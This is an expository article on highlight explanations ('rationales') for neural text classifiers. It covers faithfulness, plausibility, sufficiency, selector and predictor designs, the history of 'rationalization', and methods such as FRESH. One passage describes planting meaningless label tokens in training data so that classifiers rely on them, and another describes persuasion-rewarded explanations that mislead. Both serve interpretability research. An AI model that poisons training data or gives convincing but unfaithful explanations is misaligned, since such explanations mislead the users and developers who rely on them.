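# Rationalization in neural text classifiers: what the word means and when a highlight is an honest explanation

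## Highlights, selectors and predictors

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a product review, or "toxic" to a comment on a website. A neural text classifier does this with a neural network, whose calculation is too long and tangled for a person to follow. Researchers have therefore built systems that display, next to the label, a few words from the text that supposedly account for it. Those words form a highlight. These systems are often called "rationalizing", which in everyday speech means finding reasons for a decision after making it. The central question about a highlight is whether a reader who believes it correctly understands how the classifier produced the label.

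### What a neural text classifier computes

To train the network, developers supply thousands of texts with correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output mostly agrees with those labels. BERT-base, which many studies of highlights use, has about 110 million of these numbers. The patterns a network learns may not match a person's understanding of the task. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that should recognise arguments but instead responds to the vocabulary of particular topics.

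To label a new text, the network first converts each word into a vector (a list of numbers). A series of layers then updates the vector at each position using information from the vectors at other positions. The last layer produces a probability for every label, and the network outputs the most probable one.

This mixing hides which words mattered. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) explains that the vector at a given position may hold information from any or all of the other words in the text. A high value at the position of "sturdy" may come from "sturdy" itself, from a "not" three words earlier, or from both. Coloring the words by these values is therefore misleading, since the values reflect unknown combinations of words.

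Many methods estimate how important a single word is to a classifier's output. Some delete the word and measure how far the probability of the label falls. Others compute a gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the word's vector. The results can contradict each other. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one BERT classifier and one sentence from a set of film reviews. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names to certain labels could not have told from these scores whether the sentence supported the suspicion.

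### A toy classifier

An invented classifier, simple enough to work out by hand, makes the later arguments easier to check. It labels product reviews, and only four words count:

| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| nice | +1 |
| sturdy | +3 |
| expensive | −1 |
| flimsy | −1 |

The classifier adds up the scores of the words in the review and labels it positive if the sum is above 0 and negative otherwise. For the review "Nice design and a sturdy base, but expensive, and the clamps are flimsy," the sum is 1 + 3 − 1 − 1 = +2, so the label is positive. "Sturdy" is the only word whose removal would change the label, because the other three scores sum to −1.

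A real neural network does not add up word scores. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) warn in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that coloring the words of a text suggests a weighted sum, which is wrong for any network that combines words in a more complicated way. Some classifiers do compute weighted sums, and *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses them as a reference for sorting words into those that support a label and those that count against it. The toy classifier is one of these. Every step it takes is visible, so a fault in one of its highlights cannot be caused by a network that is hard to inspect.

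### The highlight as a mask

A highlight is a subset of the words in the input, marked as important to the classifier's decision. It is usually written as a mask, a list with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for each other word. If the input x consists of the four scored words in the order (nice, sturdy, expensive, flimsy), then the mask h = (0, 1, 0, 0) marks only "sturdy". The expression h⊙x stands for the marked text, where ⊙ means multiplication position by position, so a word multiplied by 1 stays and a word multiplied by 0 drops out. In practice, the software either deletes the unmarked words or replaces them with a placeholder.

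Many methods first give each word an importance score, which can be any number, and then turn the scores into a mask, for instance by keeping the ten highest-scoring words. This second step loses information. A mask that marks both "nice" and "sturdy" does not show that one of them weighs three times as much as the other, and a mask over all four words does not show that two of them count against the label. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that marks on single words cannot show how words act together. When a system checks a claim against a piece of evidence, for example, it may matter that the same name occurs in both.

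### Selector and predictor

Systems that produce highlights often have two components, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the text and outputs a mask. The predictor takes either the whole text or only the marked words and outputs a label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, calling the selector the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder". Other papers use "extractor" and "classifier". Lei et al. tested the design on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and other qualities separately. Where a reviewer gave five stars for appearance, the system was supposed to mark a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They required the marked text to be short and to be enough on its own for nearly the same prediction as the full text.

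The components can run in either order. In a select-then-predict system the selector goes first and the predictor receives only what it marked. With m_s for the selector and m_p for the predictor, the output of the whole system m is

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x)⊙x).

Suppose the selector marks "sturdy" in the toy review. The predictor then receives that one word, computes +3 and outputs "positive". In the reverse order the predictor labels the full text first, at +2, and the selector afterwards looks for words that support the label "positive". It too may settle on "sturdy". (In the variant called predict-select-verify, the predictor then runs again on the marked words, as a check that the label stays the same.)

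Both systems show the same review, the same label and the same word in bold, but they computed the label from different words. The first system's predictor never received "expensive" and "flimsy", while the second's did, and they lowered its sum by 2.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should select the highlight before or after predicting the label. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, want the selector to gather evidence for every label without bias and leave the decision to the predictor, which requires selecting first. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer selecting afterwards, because nothing in the select-first design prevents the selector from deciding the label before it marks any words.

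### Faithful, plausible and sufficient

A highlight is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating these properties because an explanation can have either without the other. Both terms are still standard. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines them similarly for large language models and also calls plausibility "persuasiveness".

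A highlight can be plausible but unfaithful. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier experiments with BERT classifiers trained on film reviews from IMDB. When a review contained a numerical rating such as "3 out of 10", the classifiers took the label almost entirely from the rating. If a highlight marked "dull" and "badly acted" in such a review, most readers would accept those words as the reason for a negative label, even though the label came from the rating. Plausible highlights can even appear when there is nothing to explain. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which many explanation methods gave reasonable-looking results for networks with random weights.

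The opposite case comes from an experiment by Bastings and colleagues. They invented a meaningless token for each label, inserted the tokens into copies of real reviews, and set the label of each copy to match its token, whatever the review said. They then trained a classifier on these copies mixed with the ordinary training data. On new reviews with tokens, their BERT classifiers got at least 99.7% of the labels right, while classifiers trained without the tokens got 50%, no better than guessing. The classifiers trained with the tokens must therefore have relied on them. For a review full of praise that contains the negative token, the faithful highlight is the token alone, which looks like a typing error to a reader.

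Plausibility is fairly easy to measure, because people can judge it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a work on hate speech detection, asks raters whether they would have picked similar words to justify the label. Human judgment is poorly suited to measuring faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether a highlight is faithful would not need the highlight. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

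In work on select-then-predict systems, "faithful" often has a narrower meaning. A highlight is faithful in this sense if the marked words were provably the predictor's only input. This condition does not cover how the selector chose those words.

A highlight is sufficient if the predictor, given only the marked words, outputs the same label as on the full text. The toy has 16 possible masks, and anyone can check each of them by addition. These are five:

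| Marked words | Mask | Sum | Label | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sturdy | (0, 1, 0, 0) | +3 | positive | yes |
| nice | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1 | positive | yes |
| sturdy, expensive, flimsy | (0, 1, 1, 1) | +1 | positive | yes |
| nice, expensive | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | negative | no |
| expensive, flimsy | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | negative | no |

Nine of the 16 masks are sufficient: the eight that include "sturdy" and the one that selects only "nice". So sufficiency is a weak requirement. "Nice" is sufficient on its own, but the full review would have been classified as positive without it, and a reader who took it for the main reason would be wrong.

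Sufficiency can also be measured by degree. Kamp and colleagues take the model's probability for a label on the full text and subtract its probability for that label on the marked words alone. A result of zero means the marked words suffice. A positive result means the unmarked words raised the probability, and a negative one means they lowered it. In one film review, the model gave the words "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than it gave the whole sentence. A known weakness of the measure is that the marked words alone are often ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data, so the model may behave erratically on them.

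Feng and colleagues showed that words can be sufficient for a model's answer and still be far from plausible to a human reader. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One of their tasks was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The second, "Two man is dancing on the street", shrank to the single word "dancing", and the model still answered "contradiction", with its confidence down from 0.98 to 0.71. On pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, people's accuracy dropped from 76% with the full sentence to 28% with the reduced one. Feng and colleagues took the leftover words as a sign that the models were far too confident on inputs that make no sense, and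 did not offer them as explanations.

### What people want highlights for

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses for highlights: disputing a model's decision, debugging the model and taking advice from it.

A person who disputes a decision, perhaps in court, can object that the model wrongly ignored an unmarked word, or that the marked words should have led to a different label. Whether the first objection is sound depends on whether the selector or the predictor ran first. If only "sturdy" is marked in the toy review, a dissatisfied buyer might complain that the model ignored "flimsy". The buyer is right if the selector ran first, because the predictor never received the word, but wrong if the predictor ran first, because "flimsy" took a point off the sum. In a higher-stakes example from their other paper, Jacovi and Goldberg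 describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

Developers use highlights to tell whether a model based a wrong label on the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong label from the right part. The two errors need different fixes, and an unfaithful highlight can lead a developer to attempt the wrong one. Faithful highlights have proved useful outside language. Bastings and colleagues note that colored overlays on medical images helped reveal classifiers that had linked a disease to marks left by doctors.

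Someone who takes advice from a model does not know the right answer. They can accept the label and use the highlight to learn which part of the text bears on it, or they can compare the highlight with their own expectations to decide how far to trust the model. If only punctuation is marked, they have reason to be suspicious. Highlights can help these users without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* illustrates this with an imaginary system that marks random content words when the model's label is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the better-looking highlights accompany the correct labels, even though the marked words played no part in producing those labels. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions by users do not show that a highlight is faithful.

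## What "rationalization" means

Researchers use "rationale", "rationalize" and "rationalization" for several things, only some of which involve a decision made before the reasons for it. The everyday meaning comes from psychoanalysis, where a rationalization is a false explanation. Philosophers later gave the verb a neutral meaning. Computer scientists first used "rationale" for words that people had marked in film reviews, and then for words that a program marks.

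### False reasons in psychology

Ernest Jones, a British physician and follower of Sigmund Freud, brought the word into psychoanalysis with a short paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life". He read it at the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg in the spring of 1908. Freud called the word "an indispensable term" in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929).

Jones (1913) revised the paper and reprinted it in the collection *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*. He claims that all people want to be able to give a logical account of their conduct and opinions, and that when something they did might look irrational, they justify it with a false explanation that sounds reasonable. Jones first separates explanations that people form mainly for themselves ("evasions") from those they form mainly for others ("rationalisations"), but then suggests calling both "rationalisations"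 because no sharp line divides them.

One of Jones's examples is a man who grew up among Baptists and thinks it irrational to hold a belief merely because his friends do. He examines the evidence for and against the belief, but he is already persuaded and is only looking for a pretext. Afterwards he says the evidence convinced him, and he is offended if anyone mentions his father's influence. Jones points out that the same arguments do not persuade someone from a Catholic family, which suggests that the man's upbringing decided what he believed.

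His other main example is valerian, a strong-smelling drug. Physicians once gave it for hysteria because they believed the womb wandered around the body and bad smells drove it back into place. They kept prescribing it after they dropped the theory. Teachers of neurology had to give their students a reason, so they explained that valerian was an "antispasmodic".

The people in these examples are not necessarily lying, since the Baptist believes his own account. AQR's *Rationalisation*, a glossary entry from a British association for market researchers, describes a process in which someone decides or acts, for a known reason or for none, and then gives a seemingly good reason to justify it. According to the entry, this can be anything from fully conscious to mostly unconscious.

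Jones's evidence was anecdotal, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, ran experiments on whether people can name the causes of their own judgments. In one experiment, disguised as a consumer survey, 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

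Another of their experiments tested whether particular passages of a text affected its readers. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full extract, while others read versions that left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, a passage describing the baby, or both. The students then rated how strongly the extract had affected them, and the ratings were practically the same for all versions. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage about the crib said that it had increased the effect. Students who had not read the passages predicted almost the same effects that the others reported.

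That last result suggests, as Nisbett and Wilson argue, that people often explain a reaction by applying a general theory about what usually causes it, rather than by remembering their own thinking. Anyone who shares the theory gives the same answer. Such explanations can still be correct when the real cause is one that people find plausible.

These results do not show how often people get their reasons wrong. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. Their own guesses about what would matter, however, were no better than the participants' reports. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, argues that the effects in experiments on rationalization are small and provide little evidence of how widespread or persistent it is. Stafford adds that some supposed cases could equally be people responding to reasons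 deliberately and knowingly.

### Actual reasons in philosophy

In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes," the philosopher Donald Davidson used "rationalization" to mean explaining an action by giving the agent's own reason for it. In this philosophical sense, the word does not imply that anything is false. The paper opens with the question of how a reason relates to an action when it explains the action this way (quoted in Hieronymi 2011, *Reasons for Action*). Davidson held that a reason rationalizes an action only if it leads us to see something the agent saw, or thought he saw, in the action (quoted in O'Brien, *Davidson on Justification and Rationalization*).

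Suppose a student buys a book holder because she wants her textbook to stay open and believes the holder will do this. Her wish and belief rationalize the purchase in Davidson's sense. Now suppose she also knew the purchase would annoy her brother, and liked the idea. She then had two reasons, either of which would make sense of what she did, but she may have acted on only one. Davidson held that the reason she acted on is the one that caused the action. Hieronymi thinks this answer has led to confusion and offers a different account, but she too wants to preserve the role of the agent's own reasons.

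The statement "this system rationalizes its predictions" can therefore mean either that the system gives the actual basis for its predictions (Davidson's sense) or that it gives an acceptable basis that is not the real one (Jones's sense).

### Rationales in language processing

The word reached text classification through data labelling. In 2007, Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko published a collection of film reviews that researchers still use. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, describe it as 2,000 reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", in which people have marked the passages that serve as evidence for the label. These passages are the annotators' rationales. Lei and colleagues explain that researchers gave classifiers such rationales during training to improve their predictions. Such a rationale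 records what a person regarded as evidence, not how a classifier calculated its prediction.

In 2016, Lei and colleagues applied the word to a machine's output. Their system learned to produce rationales without being given any human ones during training. They call the marked words "justifications" in some places and a "summary" in others, though only a justification needs a decision to justify. "Summary" fits one of their experiments particularly well. The task was to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a help forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The marked words were supposed to capture the main purpose of a question, and there was no positive or negative verdict to justify.

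They also considered only "extractive" rationales, which consist of words from the input, and not "abstractive" ones, which are newly written. An abstractive rationale for a positive review might be "The reviewer likes how solid the product is." Researchers have since built language models that write such a sentence as well as the label. They call this free-text self-rationalization, where "self" means that one model produces both. The term applies whether the model writes the sentence before or after the label.

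Brinner and Zarrieß use "post-hoc rationalization" for methods, such as deleting words, that explain a classifier after training. They contrast it with "rationalized classification", in which developers train a system from the start to give a rationale along with its label. "Post-hoc" here means after the classifier is trained, not after it labels a particular review. Rationalized classification includes the system of Lei and colleagues, which selects words before predicting the label. By 2025, then, "rationalization" could refer to selecting words either before or after the label.

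### Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to the word

In a footnote to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against the widespread use of "rationale" and prefer "highlight". They object that "rationale" already stands for several different concepts, and that "rationalization" attributes a human intention to the selection of words, although the model may not behave as that intention would suggest.

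The second complaint draws on research into how people explain behavior. An explanation such as "she drank the water because she was thirsty" gives a cause and also attributes a state of mind. People readily attribute states of mind even to objects that have none. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated geometric shapes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect users to treat software similarly. If a translation program always translates "doctor" with a masculine form, a user may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men. A user who sees a highlight may think that the system summarized the text before deciding, or that it was trying to justify a decision it had already made.

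Later in the paper they say that "rationalization" fits predict-select-verify, where the selector picks text to support a label that already exists, but not select-then-predict. This is consistent with the footnote. They objected that the word leads people to expect a behavior the model may not have, and a predict-select-verify system does have that behavior, although the word remains ambiguous. Awkwardly, the word does not fit most of the systems that researchers have called "rationalizing" since 2016.

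### Eight claims about a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that readers might believe about a highlight. They sort the first six into two overlapping groups. A reader may take the highlight as evidence for a decision the system had already made, or as a summary the system made before deciding.

| | Claim | Evidence | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The marked words support the decision. | yes | |
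| 2 | The system selected them after the decision. | yes | |
| 3 | They are sufficient for the decision. | yes | yes |
| 4 | The system selected them regardless of the decision. | | yes |
| 5 | The system selected them before the decision. | | yes |
| 6 | They include all the information behind the decision. | | yes |
| 7 | The predictor could decide from the pattern of marks alone. | | |
| 8 | They explain nothing. | | |

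Readers are unlikely to believe either of the last two claims, which describe ways a highlight can fail. Each of the other six is reasonable to believe about some highlight, but no highlight can satisfy all six, because claim 2 requires the system to select the words after it settles the label and claim 5 requires it to select them before.

The two claims contradict each other only if they refer to the same decision. Suppose a selector first computes a label on its own, then marks words, and the predictor then computes the label that users see. The words are marked after the selector's decision but before the predictor's. A reader told only that the words were "selected before the decision" would not know that there were two decisions.

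Other pairs of claims conflict less sharply. A program could label a review and then mark words at random, selecting them after the decision but regardless of it. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that selecting words first is incompatible with both claim 1 and claim 2. For claim 1, this depends on what "support" means. When a selector marks "sturdy" in the toy review and the predictor then outputs "positive", the word supports the label in the ordinary sense. But the selector did not mark it *in order to* support the label, because there was no label yet.

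The toy classifier also shows why it matters which bundle a reader has in mind. Suppose the predictor labels the full review first and the selector then marks "sturdy" because it supports "positive". All three claims in the evidence bundle are true, since the word supports the label, was chosen after it and is sufficient by itself. But a reader who takes the highlight for a summary will wrongly believe that the selector ignored the decision, that it went first, and that "sturdy" was the only word that affected the sum.

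### A definition with three conditions

A highlight is a rationalization of a label if it meets these conditions:

1. **Order.** The label already exists when the selection begins.
2. **Dependence.** The selection depends on the label. Given a different label for the same text, the selector would mark different words, at least for some texts.
3. **Support.** Someone presents the marked words as support for the label.

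The selector receives the text x and the finished label y, and outputs the highlight h = s(x, y). Dependence means that s(x, y′) differs from s(x, y) for at least one text x and one pair of labels y and y′. This is easy to test if the selector accepts any label. For example, suppose a selector marks the highest-scoring word for "positive" and the lowest-scoring word for "negative", taking the earlier one in a tie. In the toy review it marks "sturdy" for "positive" and "expensive" for "negative", so it passes. A selector that always marks the longest word outputs "expensive" for both labels, so its highlight is not a rationalization, even if it runs after the predictor.

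The condition about support excludes words found for another purpose. Feng and colleagues found the single word "dancing" by a procedure that depended on the model's answer, but they offered it as a sign of overconfidence. If they had offered it as the reason for the answer, it would have been a rationalization.

The definition applies equally to people who select reasons. Here are three cases:

| Case | Order | Dependence | Support | Rationalization? |
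|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge reaches a verdict and then writes the reasons | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An annotator marks words for a label she was given | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A summarizer shortens a text without knowing the question | no | no | no | no |

The judge has already reached a verdict of "guilty" and looks through the file for reasons that support it. If her verdict had been "not guilty", she would have cited other parts of the file. But some judges may make up their minds by writing. They may start to draft a conviction, find that the reasons do not hold up, and acquit. The order condition then fails, because the verdict did not exist when the judge began selecting reasons.

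Someone else chose the annotator's label, and she may disagree with it, but this makes no difference to the three conditions. She still looks for passages that fit the label, such as complaints when it is "negative". An annotator who has to choose the label herself is harder to classify, because she may mark passages as she reads and decide at the end, which is closer to gathering evidence. The word "rationale" applies to both annotators' work.

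The summarizer has no label to support. If a colleague has already decided that the review is positive but has told nobody, the label exists before the summarizer starts. Dependence still fails because the label cannot influence which sentences she keeps, so the summary is not a rationalization, even if the colleague later cites it to support the label. If the colleague instead picks out only the favorable sentences of the summary, that smaller selection meets all three conditions.

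Brinner and Zarrieß's own classifier is a borderline case. In a single pass, it computes a probability and a separate mask for each label. The mask scores how strongly each word points to that label. Computing the masks is not rationalization, because they do not depend on which label the classifier chooses. But a user who wants to know why the label is "positive" looks at the mask for "positive", so the choice of which mask to show comes after the label and depends on it. What the user sees is therefore a rationalization under this definition.

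### Whether a rationalization must deceive

Jones would say that a rationalization must deceive, since his definition includes falsehood, but the three conditions do not. A selector has no intentions, so "deceive" can only mean that its highlight leaves readers with a false belief about how the label came about. A rationalization often does this, but it does not have to.

A highlight can be a rationalization by the definition above and still give an actual reason for the label, as Davidson's sense of the word requires. Although the selector marks the words after the label is chosen, those words may already have contributed to it. In the toy review, "sturdy" had added 3 to the sum before the selector marked it. Similarly, if the judge convicted a man because of a fingerprint and afterwards writes that this was her reason, she is telling the truth, even though she selected the reason after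 the verdict.

A highlight can be correct by luck. Nisbett and Wilson found that even people's correct reports were correct only incidentally, because a plausible cause happened to be the real one. A selector that marked whatever words usually go with "positive" would be in the same position. A program can check its answer, though, by removing "sturdy" from the review and running the classifier again. The label changes, which confirms that it depended on the word. The students who read *Rabbit, Run* could not run the same check, because they could not read it afresh without the passage about the crib.

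A selector that looks only for supporting words gives a one-sided account. It marks "sturdy" and leaves out "expensive" and "flimsy". This misleads readers who believe the highlight includes everything behind the decision, but not readers who know that the classifier used the whole review and that the highlight shows only words in favor of the label. Whether a highlight misleads therefore depends on the explanation that accompanies it as well as on the words selected.

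Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more serious concern about highlights that developers design to be convincing. They note that people give explanations for various purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame and persuading. The user of a classifier wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. A selector rewarded for being convincing will provide good-looking reasons for wrong labels too, which Jacovi and Goldberg liken to an intentional lie rather than an innocent mistake. This is a good argument against rewarding a selector for being convincing, but not against selecting words after the label, because developers can use the same reward in a select-then-predict system.

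## Selecting words before predicting

In the select-then-predict system of Lei and colleagues, the selector gives every word a probability and draws a mask at random from these probabilities. Later researchers have mostly kept the order of the two components and changed how the selector learns which words to mark.

### From probabilities to a rating

Lei and colleagues used recurrent neural networks, which process a text word by word and carry information from one word to the next. The selector runs through the text in both directions, so a word's probability of being selected can depend on the words on either side of it. In the simpler version, the draw for each word is independent of the others. Suppose the selector gives the four scored words of the toy review (nice, sturdy, expensive, flimsy) the probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The mask (0, 1, 0, 0) then has probability 0.5 × 0.9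 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324. In a second version, each word's probability also depends on the draws for earlier words, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

The predictor is another recurrent network. For a beer review it outputs a rating between 0 and 1, which corresponds to the reviewer's stars.

Training adjusts both networks to lower the same cost. If h is the mask, x the text and y the correct rating, the cost is

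cost(h, x, y) = (m_p(h⊙x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ h_t + λ₂ Σ |h_t − h_{t−1}|.

The first term is the prediction error, the second counts the marked words, and the third counts the places where the marking starts or stops. Developers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and for the beer highlights, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. The mask (1, 1, 0, 0), which marks the adjacent words "nice" and "sturdy", then has a penalty of 4λ₁ because it marks two words and changes once. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) also marks two words but changes three times, so its penalty is 8λ₁. Training therefore favors short, unbroken phrases.

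Lei and colleagues wanted the marked words to be sufficient, meaning that they produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. The training loss does not measure sufficiency directly, because it compares the prediction from the marked words with the correct rating. The predictor never processes the full text during joint training unless the selector happens to mark every word.

### Why sampling makes training hard

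The selector can draw many masks for the same text, so the quantity to minimize is the average cost over all of them, weighted by their probabilities and added up over the training texts:

minimize Σ_(x,y) E_{h∼p(h|x)} [cost(h, x, y)].

The four scored words have 16 possible masks. The beer reviews average about 145 words, and a review of that length has 2¹⁴⁵ masks (more than 10⁴³), too many for any computer to go through.

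Drawing a few masks avoids this sum but makes the selector harder to train. Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the network's internal numbers. If the probability of "sturdy" rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the drawn mask usually stays the same, and so does the loss. The draw therefore blocks the gradient from the predictor to the selector.

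Lei and colleagues got around the block with a version of REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It uses the fact that the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. The gradient of the average cost for the selector is therefore

E_{h∼p(h|x)} [cost(h, x, y) × ∇ log p(h|x)].

This is again an average over masks, so a program can estimate it from a few sampled masks. In effect, training shifts probability from high-loss masks to low-loss ones.

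The estimates are noisy because each draw yields a single loss for the whole mask, not one for each word. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the system with BERT and trained it five times on sentences from film reviews, changing only the random numbers. When they had it mark one unbroken stretch of each sentence, its F1 score (a measure of correct labelling, from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. They also found that the system tended to end up marking either the whole text or nothing.

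Even without the noise, the selector and predictor depend on each other, which Dai and Goebel (2026) call a "chicken and egg" problem in *Learn from A Rationalist*. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, but the predictor learns only from the words the selector passes to it. If the selector marks poor words early on, the predictor may adapt to them, and training then does little to change the selector's choices.

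### The beer-review results

Reviewers who like the smell of a beer tend to like its taste too. The correlation between ratings of different qualities was 63.5% on average, so a system could predict the rating for smell fairly well from a sentence about taste. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues chose 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each quality in which its rating was less correlated with the others, and trained a separate system on each set.

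The highlights were tested on 994 beer reviews in which people had noted what each sentence was about. For appearance, the systems marked 14% of the text, and 96.3% of the marked words fell in sentences about appearance. For smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), they marked 7% of the text each, and 95.1% and 80.2% of the marked words fell in sentences about those aspects. A network that ranked words by attention weights, which control how much each position contributes to the result, reached 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate with about the same amount of text.

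These were strong results in 2016, but they measure plausibility. A marked "the" counts as correct if its sentence is about the right quality, regardless of why the selector marked it.

### A mask that lets gradients through

Before the experiment with meaningless tokens, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, found a way to train the selector without REINFORCE. Their mask values can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. They called the distribution of these values HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution on which it builds. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, and the program then computes a mask value in four steps:

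1. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. It computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
3. It stretches the range slightly, for instance with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. It replaces a negative t with 0 and a t above 1 with 1.

If k is 0.05, t is −0.04 and the mask value is 0. If k is 0.95, t is 1.04 and the mask value is 1. If k is 0.5, the mask value stays at 0.5. All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on the network. For a given u, a small change in a or b changes any in-between mask value smoothly, so the selector can be trained with ordinary gradients.

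A second change was in how the length of the highlight was set. Lei and colleagues had to try different penalty weights until the system marked a reasonable amount of text. With HardKuma, a program can calculate the expected number of marked words exactly, so Bastings and colleagues could set a target, such as 13% of the text, and let training adjust the penalty to meet it. On the beer reviews, 98.1% of the marked words fell in the right sentences for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, with almost the same amount of text marked as before.

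The drawback is that a highlight is no longer always a true mask. Even after training, a word can receive a value such as 0.5, and the predictor then gets a weakened version of its vector. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a value above 0 as selected. Showing only the words with a value of 1 would leave out some words that the predictor received.

### FRESH

Jain and colleagues removed the joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency Thresholding), has three stages:

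1. Developers train a BERT classifier, the support model, to predict labels from full texts.
2. For each text, a program takes importance scores for the words from the support model. It then keeps either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken stretch with the highest total score.
3. Developers train a second BERT classifier, the predictor, on these extracts alone.

The scores can come from any method, including attention weights and gradients. They do not have to describe the support model correctly, because users never see that model's label. The predictor still receives only the extract.

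Separate training made the results much steadier. On the same film-review sentences, FRESH's F1 score ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 over five runs when words were scored by attention weights and selected in unbroken stretches.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to take the predictor's place. Three people each labelled 100 long film reviews as positive or negative from extracts of about 30% of the text. Their majority label was right for 92% of the reviews when FRESH had chosen an unbroken passage, and for 84% with a random passage of the same length. Most of the success did not depend on choosing the passage well, because almost any third of a long film review reveals the reviewer's opinion.

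### FRESH and the order of events

FRESH selects words before its predictor computes a label, but the word scores come from another model already trained to predict that label. That model may make its own decision before the words are selected, depending on how the program obtains the scores.

The program needs an output before it can compute a gradient score for any word. If a developer uses the gradient for the support model's most probable label, that label exists before the selection begins, and a different label would generally produce different scores. If someone then presents the highlight as support for that label, the highlight meets all three conditions for a rationalization. It is not a rationalization of the predictor's label, which does not exist yet.

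Attention scores are a less clear case. Jain and colleagues took them from the second-to-last layer of the support model, before the last layer had produced a label. But training had shaped those attention weights to help predict the label, and a layer so close to the end may already contain most of the information that determines it.

The two models can also disagree. In the toy review, suppose the support model computes +2 from the full text and outputs "positive", but a badly chosen score makes the program keep only "flimsy". The predictor then outputs "negative". A user sees "flimsy" and the label "negative", which are consistent, and can't tell that the support model classified the review as positive.

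FRESH therefore selects words before the predictor receives its input, but its selector has access to the final task. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that select-then-predict highlights could serve as genuine summaries only if the selector had no access to that task, and they knew of no system that met this condition.

### What the design guarantees

All the systems described so far aim to guarantee that unmarked words do not reach the predictor. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) call this "certification of exclusion" in *Breaking Free from MMI*. Formally, if two texts x and x′ yield the same marked text, so that m_s(x)⊙x = m_s(x′)⊙x′, the system gives both the same label. The guarantee's main attraction is that it holds however complicated the predictor is, so nobody has to inspect the network's internal numbers to confirm it.

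The software must remove the unmarked words before the predictor mixes information between positions. Otherwise, the vector for a marked word like "sturdy" could contain information from an unmarked word like "flimsy". FRESH gives the predictor a new, shorter text. Other systems replace the vectors of the unmarked words with zeros at the predictor's input.

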